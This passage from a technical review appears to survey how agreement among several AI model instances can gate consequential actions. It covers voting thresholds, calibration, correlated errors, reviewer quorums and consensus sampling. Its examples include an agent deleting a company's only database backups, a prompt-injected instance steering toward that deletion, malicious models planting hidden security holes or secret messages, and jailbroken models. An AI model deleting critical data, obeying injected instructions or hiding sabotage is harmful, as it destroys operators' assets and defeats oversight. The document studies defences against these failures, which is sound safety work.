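The share of right answers among refusals depends heavily on how good the model is at the task. In a set of 236 tasks that Sethi reanalyzed, four samples gave the right answer 83.5 percent of the time. Keeping only the 142 tasks with the highest agreement raised accuracy to about 97.3 percent. By our arithmetic, about 63 percent of the answers to the other 94 tasks were right, which is close to the result for Llama in Mehta's experiment.

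Ding studied much harder questions, from GPQA and the mathematics competition AIME. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 reached 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of cases. Refusing the other 23 percent raised accuracy only from 48 to 52 percent. About a third of the refused answers were right, a smaller share than in Mehta's experiment.

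GPT-4.1-mini did better when its prompt told it to reason step by step. An 80 percent threshold, which it met on 59 percent of questions, then raised its accuracy from 58 to 72 percent, a gain similar to Llama's in Mehta's experiment. These are older models, but Ding saw a similar pattern in a small test of Claude Opus 4.7. Claude met the threshold on 88 percent of 48 questions and was right on 64 percent of those, compared with 58 percent overall.

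Small samples also limit the choice of threshold. Three runs can only give agreement scores of one third, two thirds or 1, so many questions tie. In Sethi's example, a model kept 30 of 50 arithmetic answers, and those 30 appeared to be 100 percent accurate. But the cutoff fell inside a group of eight tied answers, and accuracy could have been as low as 96.7 percent depending on which of the eight the model kept. An operator can avoid the problem by accepting or refusing all tied cases together.

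### Calibrating the threshold on known cases

In conformal calibration, the operator chooses a target and uses cases with known outcomes to find the threshold, whereas the rules so far fix a threshold in advance and then measure the result. The split version sets the threshold on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Mehta used 70 percent of the questions for calibration and 30 percent for testing, and repeated this over 500 random splits.

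Suppose an operator has 70 calibration questions and wants to answer at least 60 percent of new ones. The operator ranks the 70 agreement scores from highest to lowest and uses the 43rd as the threshold. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 71 positions in the combined ranking. Its chance of reaching the threshold is therefore at least 43/71, or 60.6 percent. This holds for any distribution of scores, so statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free.

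Such a guarantee covers only the target the operator chose. Here that target is coverage, so the guarantee would hold even if every answer were wrong. To limit false commits, the operator can calibrate on wrong answers instead. If 14 of the 70 calibration answers are wrong and the threshold is above all their scores, a new wrong answer has at most a 1 in 15 chance of exceeding it. But if all runs agreed on even one of the 14, that answer already has the highest possible score, and the system could meet this target only by refusing everything. In Mehta's data, all three runs agreed on 28 to 62 percent of the wrong majority answers (our arithmetic again), so an operator might have to accept a much weaker target.

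The probability is also an average over calibration sets and new cases, so it doesn't apply to each kind of request separately. A system could meet its overall target and still fail on refunds in foreign currencies, for example. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, so it no longer applies if customers change their behavior or fraudsters learn which requests succeed. Lin and colleagues note that many older methods assume cases are independent and come from a single distribution, which is generally not true for agents interacting with an environment.

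Mehta reports that simple unanimity gave nearly the same accuracy at each coverage level as the calibrated threshold, and counts unanimity's not needing calibration data as an advantage. The match is unsurprising, since both rules rank questions by agreement. But without known outcomes, an operator could not tell how accurate the system was. The same three-out-of-three rule was 88 percent accurate for GPT-5 and 73 percent accurate for Gemini, and an operator could not have detected the difference from the votes alone. Sethi set no threshold on separate data and explicitly claims no distribution-free guarantee.

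An agreement score cannot serve as a probability of being right, because in Mehta's experiment agreement differed from accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

### Tool calls and code changes

A HotpotQA agent only reads documents, so it can finish three runs before the system chooses an answer. Three instances handling a refund must either stop and compare results before issuing the payment or work in separate copies of the system, which also keeps their runs independent. False refusals may also affect some people more than others. Mehta warns that filtering by agreement could systematically refuse rare types of question or requests in minority languages.

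*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studies actions closer to consequential ones. Six models each performed 19 office tasks, ten times per task, using simulated tools for email, calendars and similar work. Runs of the same task usually called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The arguments of those calls, such as search terms and message text, were less similar, averaging 0.69.

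Runs were correct 90.2 percent of the time when a model's tool sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2 percent of the time otherwise. Overall, 77.1 percent of runs were correct, so by our arithmetic a rule that refused the less similar group would block about 28 correct runs and 17 incorrect ones per 100. The trade-off is almost the same as for Llama on HotpotQA. The difference in accuracy partly follows from the scoring, because a run that skipped a required tool counted as wrong and also made the sequences less similar. Yagubyan also did not control for difficulty, and the deliberately ambiguous tasks had the least consistent sequences.

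Differences in arguments did not significantly predict failure. If that holds more widely, a system that requires identical function calls will refuse many right actions over harmless details such as capitalization in a name. But the scoring checked only certain key arguments, and a difference in the amount of a refund matters. An operator could require exact agreement on the amount and the recipient but let the wording of the confirmation email vary.

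Some newer agents have the opposite problem of rarely disagreeing. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) sampled function calls five times from several unnamed models. For two versions of a widely used commercial model, 94 to 96 percent of the repeated calls were identical. A consensus rule would refuse few of those calls, right or wrong, and agreement detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two more variable open-weight models, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81.

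As an alternative, Zhao and colleagues had a smaller model read each proposed call and used the probabilities it assigned to the call's contents to score it. For the commercial models, this raised the AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.77. They also tested a rule that commits to the highest-scoring half of the calls and escalates the rest. Accuracy among the committed calls rose by 5 points on one set of function-calling tasks and 16 on another. The escalated half must have been 5 and 16 points less accurate than average, so human reviewers might still spend much of their time approving correct calls.

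The choice of what to compare is especially important for code changes. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt each of 50 real software bugs five times and ran the projects' tests on their patches. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fixed the bug in all five attempts on 27 of the 50 tasks. Yet its patches for the same task had an average textual similarity of only 0.13 out of 1, the lowest of the four models. A rule requiring identical patches would probably have refused most of those 27 tasks.

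If the instances only had to agree that some patch should go in, GPT-5 would never have refused, because it submitted a patch in all 250 attempts, but only 44 percent of those patches passed the tests. A middle option is to run the proposed programs and group them by how they behave. When Zhao and colleagues grouped code samples by their results on public tests, using agreement to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, compared with 0.52 to 0.64 without running the code.

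Sometimes the right action is to change nothing. In another test, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave the agent the original bug report. The models edited the already correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs. If runs were independent at those rates, a majority of three would leave the code alone in at most about 35 percent of cases.

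## Does agreement among instances of one model show that the action is right?

By the earlier calculation, five independent approvals raise the odds that a refund is right from 9:1 to more than 500,000:1. Five instances of one model rarely provide evidence that strong, because they have the same weights, and a request that misleads one will often mislead the others. Counting votes cannot reveal this kind of shared error, because the instances all vote the same way.

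### The jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a vote goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between two options, and each picks the right one with probability p. If the votes are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k)

If p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 68 percent of the time with 5 voters, 85 percent with 25 and 98 percent with 101. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only 2 percent of the time.

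Independence means that once we know whether a refund is right, knowing one instance's vote doesn't help us predict another's. Separate samples from one model usually don't meet this condition, and Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) show why in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. The samples are drawn independently for any one request, but the chance of error varies between requests. A model might almost always approve a fraud with a well-forged receipt but almost never approve a crude one. So if one instance wrongly approves a request, the request is probably a convincing fraud, and the other instances will probably approve it too.

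The correlation between two instances' results, measured across many cases, is

ρ = Var(p_k) / (p̄ (1 − p̄))

where p_k is the chance that an instance is right on case k, p̄ is the average of these chances, and Var is their variance. The correlation is 0 if every case is equally hard. It is 1 if the model is always right on some cases and always wrong on the rest. In the earlier example of a model that is evenly split on one harmful refund in five and rejects the others, ρ is 0.44.

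As more instances vote on a case, the result approaches the model's most common answer. Voting therefore removes occasional errors, but it makes a wrong result nearly certain on cases the model usually gets wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that the accuracy of a very large group differs from that of a single instance by at most 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ). If one instance is right 90 percent of the time (p̄ = 0.9) and the correlation ρ is 0.78, voting can add no more than 4 percentage points.

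### How many votes are five instances worth?

The average of N independent votes varies less than a single vote, and its variance is N times smaller. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The group is then only as precise as a smaller independent group of size

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of votes. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, where neighbors tend to give similar answers. As N grows, N_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

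Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the correlation in 13 models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using up to 30 samples at temperature 0.4. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 across models and tasks and averaged 0.78. The table gives the formula's results for these values.

| Correlation | Five instances | Thirty instances | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | none |
| 0.53 (lowest) | 1.60 | 1.83 | 1.89 |
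| 0.78 (average) | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.97 (highest) | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

At the average correlation, five instances are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, and another 25 add almost nothing. The experiment's voting results are consistent with this. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the 13 models when the group's answer is the most common one.

| Questions | One sample right | Gain from voting, 2 to 30 samples | At least one of 30 right |
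|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 34.3% | +0.3 points | 54.4% |
| The same with larger numbers (GSM-Hard) | 18.0% | +1.0 | 28.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 29.7% | +1.3 | 47.1% |
| Difficult general knowledge (MMLU-Hard) | 52.4% | +0.8 | 67.7% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 83.1% | +0.8 | 88.4% |

The last column shows that the right answer often appeared among the 30 samples, but usually in too few of them to win the vote. On other questions it never appeared. For comparison, Mehta's models were consistently wrong on 5.5 to 10 percent of tasks.

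The prompts in this experiment asked for the answer before any explanation, which lowered accuracy and probably raised the correlation. Two models reasoned first anyway. Their average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others, and going from one sample to 30 raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Most current agents also reason before they act, so their votes may be somewhat stronger evidence than the averages suggest. But the experiment tested only 13 models, all small by current standards.

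Raising the temperature makes instances disagree more often but doesn't improve their judgment. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for one Qwen model, the correlation between instances fell and more groups contained a right answer. The vote's accuracy stayed the same because the added variety was mostly different wrong answers.

Averaging numerical proposals has the same weakness. In the same study, ten of the models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, errors shared by all samples from a model accounted for about 87 percent of the squared error, and averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6 percent. Some reference answers were implausible, but excluding them only lowered the shared part to 82 percent. If a model systematically overestimates how much a customer is owed, five instances will agree on roughly the same excessive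 refund.

### What a strict threshold buys when errors are shared

A simple model shows how shared errors affect the choice of a consensus threshold. Suppose the five refund instances share one judgment, right or wrong, in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. Each instance still makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.5, slightly below the lowest that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

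If all five must approve, the system pays a wrong refund with probability

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 5.0%

The first term covers the cases in which the instances share a wrong judgment, and no threshold can remove it. The probability of withholding a right refund is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 25%

The same method gives the results for the other thresholds.

| Approvals required | Wrong refunds paid (false commits) | Right refunds withheld (false refusals) |
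|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 25% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority lowers false commits by less than half a percentage point and raises false refusals almost fivefold. With independent votes, it cuts false commits from 0.86 to 0.001 percent. Adding more instances does not help either, since a majority of 100 would still pay about 5 percent of wrong refunds.

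Unanimous approval is also much weaker evidence in this model. It is 14.9 times as likely for a right refund as for a wrong one, so it raises the odds that the refund is right from 9 to 1 to about 134 to 1. If a false commit is 1,000 times as harmful as a false refusal, the system should refuse even when all five instances approve. Over the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, committing whenever at least four approve would cause about 51,000 units of harm, compared with about 1,200 if the instances' errors were independent. Refusing every request would cause 9,000.

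If judgments were either fully shared or fully independent, four approvals and one rejection would be stronger evidence than five approvals, at 6,561 to 1. The dissent would prove that the instances were judging independently, whereas a unanimous vote may be one judgment repeated five times. Real models don't fit that assumption exactly. In Mehta's experiment, answers on which all three runs agreed were more accurate than majority answers overall, so unanimity was still a good sign. But an operator should be careful about how much to infer from it. *Scaling Sameness*, Gradient Institute's explainer on failures in multi-agent systems, recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign.

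A more gradual model leads to a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each voter j a hidden score

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

where U is a random number common to all voters, representing the difficulty of the case, and ξ_j is a random number for that voter alone. The voter makes a mistake if its score is below a cutoff. Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, so its values are not directly comparable with the correlations between errors above. Turkmen and colleagues prove that even with infinitely many voters and the best possible way of combining their votes, the error rate never falls below

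Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of one voter and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 90 percent of the time, the floor is 0.2 percent at ρ = 0.2, 3.5 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 7.3 percent at ρ = 0.78.

Shared errors have an even larger effect on unanimous mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, with hidden scores of this kind. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. At ρ = 0.2 it happens about once in 2,000 cases, and at ρ = 0.5 about once in 66. An operator who estimates this risk by multiplying individual error rates could therefore underestimate it by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

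It is safer to estimate from past cases how correlated the errors are and choose the voting threshold based on that estimate. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this with votes from 28 language models on four tasks. Its fitted model predicts the losses on new cases and selects thresholds for when false acceptance and false rejection are not equally harmful.

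### A mixed quorum for server changes

Computer engineers have long used agreement protocols such as Paxos to keep copies of a system consistent. The machines agree on which command comes next, so every copy carries out the same commands in the same order even if some machines crash. He and Yu (2026) point out in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that these protocols do not check whether a command is a good idea.

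In their example, an AI agent has to free space on a database server and finds a directory named "/backups/active/". The agent assumes that "active" refers to backups still in preparation and decides to delete them, but they are the only copies the company could use to restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. Paxos would repeat the deletion on every machine. Fixed security rules might allow it too, because they check permissions and the form of a request, not the agent's reasoning.

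He and Yu propose having a group of models, called a quorum, review each change before it takes effect. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of the evidence it used. Each reviewer works separately, with read-only access to the relevant data, and returns a signed vote to approve or reject the change. A separate gate carries out the change only after checking the votes and signatures, so neither the agent nor the reviewers can change the server directly.

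How much approval a change needs depends on its risk score R:

R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU)

R_base = max(B · P, γI, λD)

All the inputs are between 0 and 1. B is the share of the system that the change affects, P is the level of privilege it requires, I is how irreversible it is, D is how sensitive the data are, and U is how much relevant information is missing. The constants γ, λ and η set the weights of the factors. Because the formula takes the maximum, an irreversible deletion counts as risky even if it affects few machines. For example, suppose B = 0.2, P = 0.5, I = 0.9, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, and all the constants are 1. The base risk is 0.9, and the missing information raises R to 0.95.

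The system approves a change if

Σ w_i c_i ≥ τ(R)

where the sum covers only the reviewers that vote to approve. The weight w_i reflects a reviewer's reliability in the field, and c_i is a confidence score that the system calculates mainly from the reviewer's past performance. The threshold τ rises with the risk. At the same time, the highest correlation allowed between any two reviewers falls, so riskier changes require a more varied quorum. In the experiment, low-risk changes went to two reviewers, medium-risk changes to four and high-risk changes to seven. If the system can't find a suitable quorum, it rejects the change or escalates it.

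Each reviewer has a role, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer. A reviewer whose role is critical to a change can also veto it by rejecting it with enough confidence. For example, the backup reviewer could block a deletion, while an objection from the cost reviewer might only reduce the total approval. Limiting vetoes this way avoids the many false refusals that would occur if every reviewer could block every change.

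He and Yu tested the system on 500 invented server changes, 310 of them safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 to set the weights and confidence scores and the other 400 for testing. The main results leave out the ambiguous cases and cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, each tried five times. The table gives results for the full system, versions with one component changed, and three alternatives. The single agent reviewed its own proposal, and the quorum of one model consisted of instances with different random draws.

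| System | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed security rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Single agent | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Quorum of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full mixed quorum | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Mixed quorum without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Mixed quorum without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Mixed quorum labeled "no diversity" | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixed quorum with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

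The quorum of one model approved slightly more unsafe changes than the single agent, but the difference is within the margin of error. The full mixed quorum approved about 2 in 600 unsafe changes and rejected fewer safe changes than the single agent. Its median review took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, and cost half a cent to eight cents.

These results probably exaggerate the benefit of mixing models. The mixed quorum used four kinds of model, including two leading general-purpose models from different companies, while the single-model quorum used only the compact, low-latency model. The single-model quorum's poor result may therefore be due to a weaker model as well as shared errors. An operator choosing between five copies of a strong model and a mixed panel would need to see the mixed quorum compared with one made up entirely of instances of a leading model, which He and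 Yu did not test.

The study has other weaknesses. He and Yu wrote the scenarios from templates, labeled them and tested their own system on them. They tuned the system on cases from the same collection as the test cases, so it might perform worse on unfamiliar changes. The main results leave out the ambiguous cases, where a decision to refuse or escalate matters most. It is also unclear what the "no diversity" version changed, since it approved 6.9 percent of unsafe changes, while using one model for every reviewer led to 21.0 percent being approved.

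He and Yu also simulated what would happen if the reviewers' errors were more or less correlated.

| Correlation | Unsafe approvals, mixed quorum | Unsafe approvals, one model | Safe changes rejected, mixed quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% | 4.1% |

The single-model quorum approved unsafe changes at the same rate in the real test as in the simulation with full correlation, which suggests that it was hardly a better check than one instance of the compact model. The mixed quorum's rate in the real test, 0.3 percent, corresponds to a correlation between 0 and 0.25. Even at full correlation, where additional reviewers cannot catch each other's mistakes, the mixed quorum approved far fewer unsafe changes than the single-model quorum. That part of its advantage must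 have another source, most likely its stronger models.

### Different roles and different contexts

An operator with only one model could give each instance a different role, such as "skeptical verifier." *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026), one of the few studies of how much this changes the instances' reasoning, tested three instances of Qwen2.5-14B as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert on 100 school mathematics problems. A separate model converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average similarity between explanations was 0.888, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction. By another measure, the effective rank, the three explanations covered about 2.17 independent directions out of a possible 3.

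These figures do not prove that the roles were useless. Three explanations of the same problem will have similar meanings even if one contains a crucial correction, and the paper acknowledges that its measure partly reflects a shared topic rather than shared reasoning. The two figures are also nearly the same measurement, since a similarity of 0.888 among three explanations implies an effective rank of about 2.2. The paper's proposed remedy, giving more weight to unusual explanations, changed accuracy by no more than the normal variation between runs.

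Roles appeared to matter much more in the server experiment, where replacing the specialized roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals from 0.3 to 14.8 percent. A role like backup reviewer is closer to a difference in context, because the reviewer has a specific thing to check and specific data to check it against. A "skeptical verifier" works on the same problem as the other instances, with a different attitude.

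*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) provides better evidence that different contexts can help. It uses one model to decide whether speakers in recordings of city council meetings are members of the public. Three classifiers used the same weights but received different inputs. For each classifier, 24 to 30 percent of its errors were ones that neither of the others made. A majority vote of the three was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any of them alone.

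The study also tested a stricter rule on a pair of classifiers, counting a speaker as a member of the public only if both agreed. This gave the highest precision of any combination, with 93 percent of its "public" labels correct, but it missed more members of the public. A refund system could similarly give its instances different inputs, with one seeing the purchase history, another the fraud policy and a third the customer's messages. But most of each classifier's errors in the study still overlapped with another's, so different inputs weaken the correlation between errors without removing it.

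### Different models

Models from different companies have different weights, but they often learn from similar data by similar methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent they are. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and took the most common human label as the right answer.

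The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time when any model disagreed.

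Some of these "errors" are debatable, since people often disagreed about the right label. But Kohli found a similar effective number of votes, 2.7, on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed. The results were also similar on two other sets of language questions, where the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

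Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference to the effective number of votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Fortuna and Bertalanič observed the opposite in models that reason by default, though they compared different models and looked at samples from each one.

Mistakes were almost as correlated between models from different companies (0.39 on average) as between models from the same company (about 0.44). The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Kohli also tried giving more weight to more accurate models and using a statistical method that estimates each model's typical errors. Across four sets of tasks, these methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

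Two other studies found a similar overlap. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), when two models with different origins were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 43.9 percent of the time, 11.6 points more than chance would predict. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models to judge whether answers were correct. The best jury of three different models was right 89.61 percent of the time, just 0.06 points more than the best single judge.

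A stronger model may not solve the problem either. Gradient Institute cites a comparison of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. Errors were most strongly correlated among the largest and most accurate models.

Mixing models still has some value. In a pool of five models that Fortuna and Bertalanič selected for accuracy, the correlation between models was 0.37, about half the average for samples from one model. The pool was right 83.2 percent of the time, 22 points above its members' average but below the strongest member's 86.8 percent. Equal votes let weaker models outvote a better one. On the estimation questions, where no member was so dominant, a pool of five small models had a typical error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for its best member.

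Turkmen and colleagues argue that an operator should choose models for the new information they add, not just for their individual accuracy. On one medical question in their tests, three of the most accurate models, all versions of GPT, made the same mistake. A panel of models from different companies got the question right, even though its members were less accurate on average. Their selection method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that contributes most to the current group. On two sets of questions and one set of film reviews, this method outperformed taking the most accurate models. To use it, an operator needs past cases with known answers to compare the candidates' errors.

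### Comparing evidence instead of counting votes

Sometimes one of five instances notices a forged receipt that the other four miss, and a majority vote discards the only useful observation. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases where the majority has converged on the same faulty reasoning.

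Yang and colleagues' system splits each agent's explanation into steps and merges equivalent steps into a tree, whose branches show where the agents first disagree. An auditor model then compares the evidence on each side of the split, without treating the number of supporters as proof. Because language models tend to favor the majority, the auditor was also trained on examples in which popularity was an unreliable guide.

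When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor recovered the right answer in 65 percent of such cases for school mathematics and 82 percent for a set of competition problems. Across all questions in four test sets, it improved accuracy by only about 3.2 points on average, because such cases are a fraction of the total. The experiments used small Llama and Qwen models on questions with known answers, and the auditor may be less reliable when it has to judge the consequences of an action. If all the instances accept the forged receipt, their explanations contain no dissenting branch for the auditor to examine.

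## Can a rule that commits or abstains carry a safety guarantee?

Every threshold discussed so far depends on error rates and error correlations that an operator has to estimate from past cases. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule whose safety bound holds without those estimates. The rule draws on several models, some of which may be malicious, and either returns one of their outputs or abstains, which for a joint action means refusing. The bound limits the system's risk relative to the risk of its safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

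Consensus sampling is meant for harms that no inspection of an output can reliably reveal, such as a security hole planted in working code or a secret message hidden in a picture. It instead compares the probabilities that the models give each output, on the principle that an output is safer if several models could easily have produced it.

### From a candidate to a commit

For a given request, each of k models has a probability distribution over possible outputs. Here the outputs are actions, and p_i(y) is the probability that distribution i gives to action y. The operator chooses two whole numbers: s, the number of distributions assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The system then works as follows:

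1. Pick one of the k distributions at random and draw a candidate action y from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k distributions gives to y, and sort these from the smallest, p_(1)(y), to the largest, p_(k)(y).
3. Commit to y with probability α(y), the mean of the s smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all k:

   α(y) = [(1/s) Σ_{i≤s} p_(i)(y)] / [(1/k) Σ_i p_i(y)]

4. Otherwise, return to step 1. After R failed attempts, refuse.

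Step 1 draws y with a probability equal to the mean of the probabilities that all k distributions give it. Multiplying this mean by α(y) cancels the denominator of α(y), so in any one attempt the system commits to y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of those probabilities. A malicious distribution can give a harmful action a probability of 1, but the chance of committing to that action in any one attempt stays close to zero if s other distributions give it almost no probability.

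Suppose three instances have to free disk space, and the third has read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instruction to delete the backups. The only possible actions are compressing old files, which is harmless, and deleting the backups. The operator sets s to 2.

| Action | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
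| Compress files | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Delete backups | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

In one attempt, the system compresses the files with probability 0.53, deletes the backups with probability 0.03, and does neither with probability 0.44. The next table shows the results for more attempts and compares them with simple votes in which each instance draws one action.

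| Rule | Compresses files | Deletes backups | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one random instance | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 53% | 3.0% | 44% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 76% | 4.3% | 19% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 5 | 93% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Two votes out of three | 95% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Three votes out of three | 9.4% | 0.07% | 91% |

With two possible actions, a majority vote does about as well as five attempts at consensus sampling. Consensus sampling is more useful when there are many possible outputs. If three instances each write a cleanup script, they will almost never write the same one, so a vote on exact matches would fail. But the system can still check whether the other instances might have written a given script.

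The number of attempts does not affect how reliable the commits are. For every value of R in the example, 5.4 percent of commits are deletions. A smaller R reduces the risk only because the system commits less often.

### What the theorem promises

Let U be any set of unsafe actions, and let q(U) be the probability that the system commits to one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

q(U) ≤ R · (1/s) Σ_{i=1}^{s} p_(i)(U)

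where p_(i)(U) is the i-th smallest of the k distributions' own probabilities of choosing an action in U. In words, the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest distributions. In a single attempt, the chance of an unsafe commit cannot exceed that average, because the system uses the s smallest probabilities for each action. Allowing R attempts multiplies the chance by at most R. In the example, the bounds for one, two and five attempts are 3, 6 and 15 percent, compared with actual risks of 3.0, 4.3 and 5.3 percent.

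The theorem holds for every set U at once, so nobody has to list the unsafe actions in advance. It does not require errors to be independent, and the remaining distributions can be arbitrarily bad. If fewer than s distributions are safe, the inequality still holds, but the average on the right-hand side may be so large that the inequality gives no useful guarantee.

A smaller s tightens the bound because the average then includes only the safest distributions. But it also means that fewer malicious distributions are needed to block a good action, and it can raise the actual risk. With s = 1 and five attempts, the bound in the example falls from 15 to 10 percent, but the probability of deleting the backups rises from 5.3 to 7.9 percent. The third instance now lowers the mean for compression to 0.10, so the system usually rejects compression and keeps drawing new candidates, some of which are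 deletions. Setting s = k accepts every candidate, which is the same as following a random instance.

The probability of refusing is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance of committing in one attempt, or 0.56 in the example. Z depends on how much the distributions overlap. For a set S of safe distributions, the overlap is

Δ(S) = Σ_y min_{i∈S} p_i(y)

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no action is possible under all of them. If more than half of the distributions are safe (s > k/2), the probability of refusing is at most

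(1 − Δ_a(S)/s)^R

where a = k − s is the number of distributions not assumed to be safe, and Δ_a(S) is the largest overlap among any a + 1 members of S. For three distributions of which two are safe, an overlap of 0.2 limits refusals to 0.9^R. It takes 22 attempts to bring this below 10 percent, and by then the system's risk could be 22 times the average risk of the safe distributions.

Because of that multiplication, the guarantee is useful only for very rare harms. If safe instances plant a security hole once in a billion scripts, 22 times that risk is still tiny. If they wrongly approve 10 percent of invalid refunds, as in the earlier example, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is useless. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) makes this point about current models, which he estimates might be "jailbroken" (tricked into breaking their rules) 5 percent of the time.

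The theorem also limits how much a malicious minority can steer the system. Kalai and colleagues show that consensus sampling gives the same results as a procedure that draws R candidates from the safe distributions alone, then lets the malicious distributions influence only which candidate, if any, the system carries out. That choice has R + 1 possible outcomes, including abstention, so it conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 3 bits when R is 7.

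The idea comes from copyright law, where copying requires access to the original work. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model trained without a particular copyrighted work. If the model gives every output at most 2^k times the probability that the safe model gives it, then it is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to reproduce the work. Here k is a number of bits, not a number of models. One way to build such a system is to split the data in two so that no work is in both halves, train a model on each half, and favor outputs that both models could have produced. In consensus sampling, R corresponds to 2^k, and malicious models correspond to models that have memorized a book.

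### What happens when every instance has the same distribution?

Instances of one model with the same context and settings all have the same distribution, p. Kalai and colleagues don't work through this case, but we can derive the result directly from their formula. Every probability that the system looks up for a candidate y equals p(y), so

α(y) = [(1/s) · s · p(y)] / [(1/k) · k · p(y)] = 1

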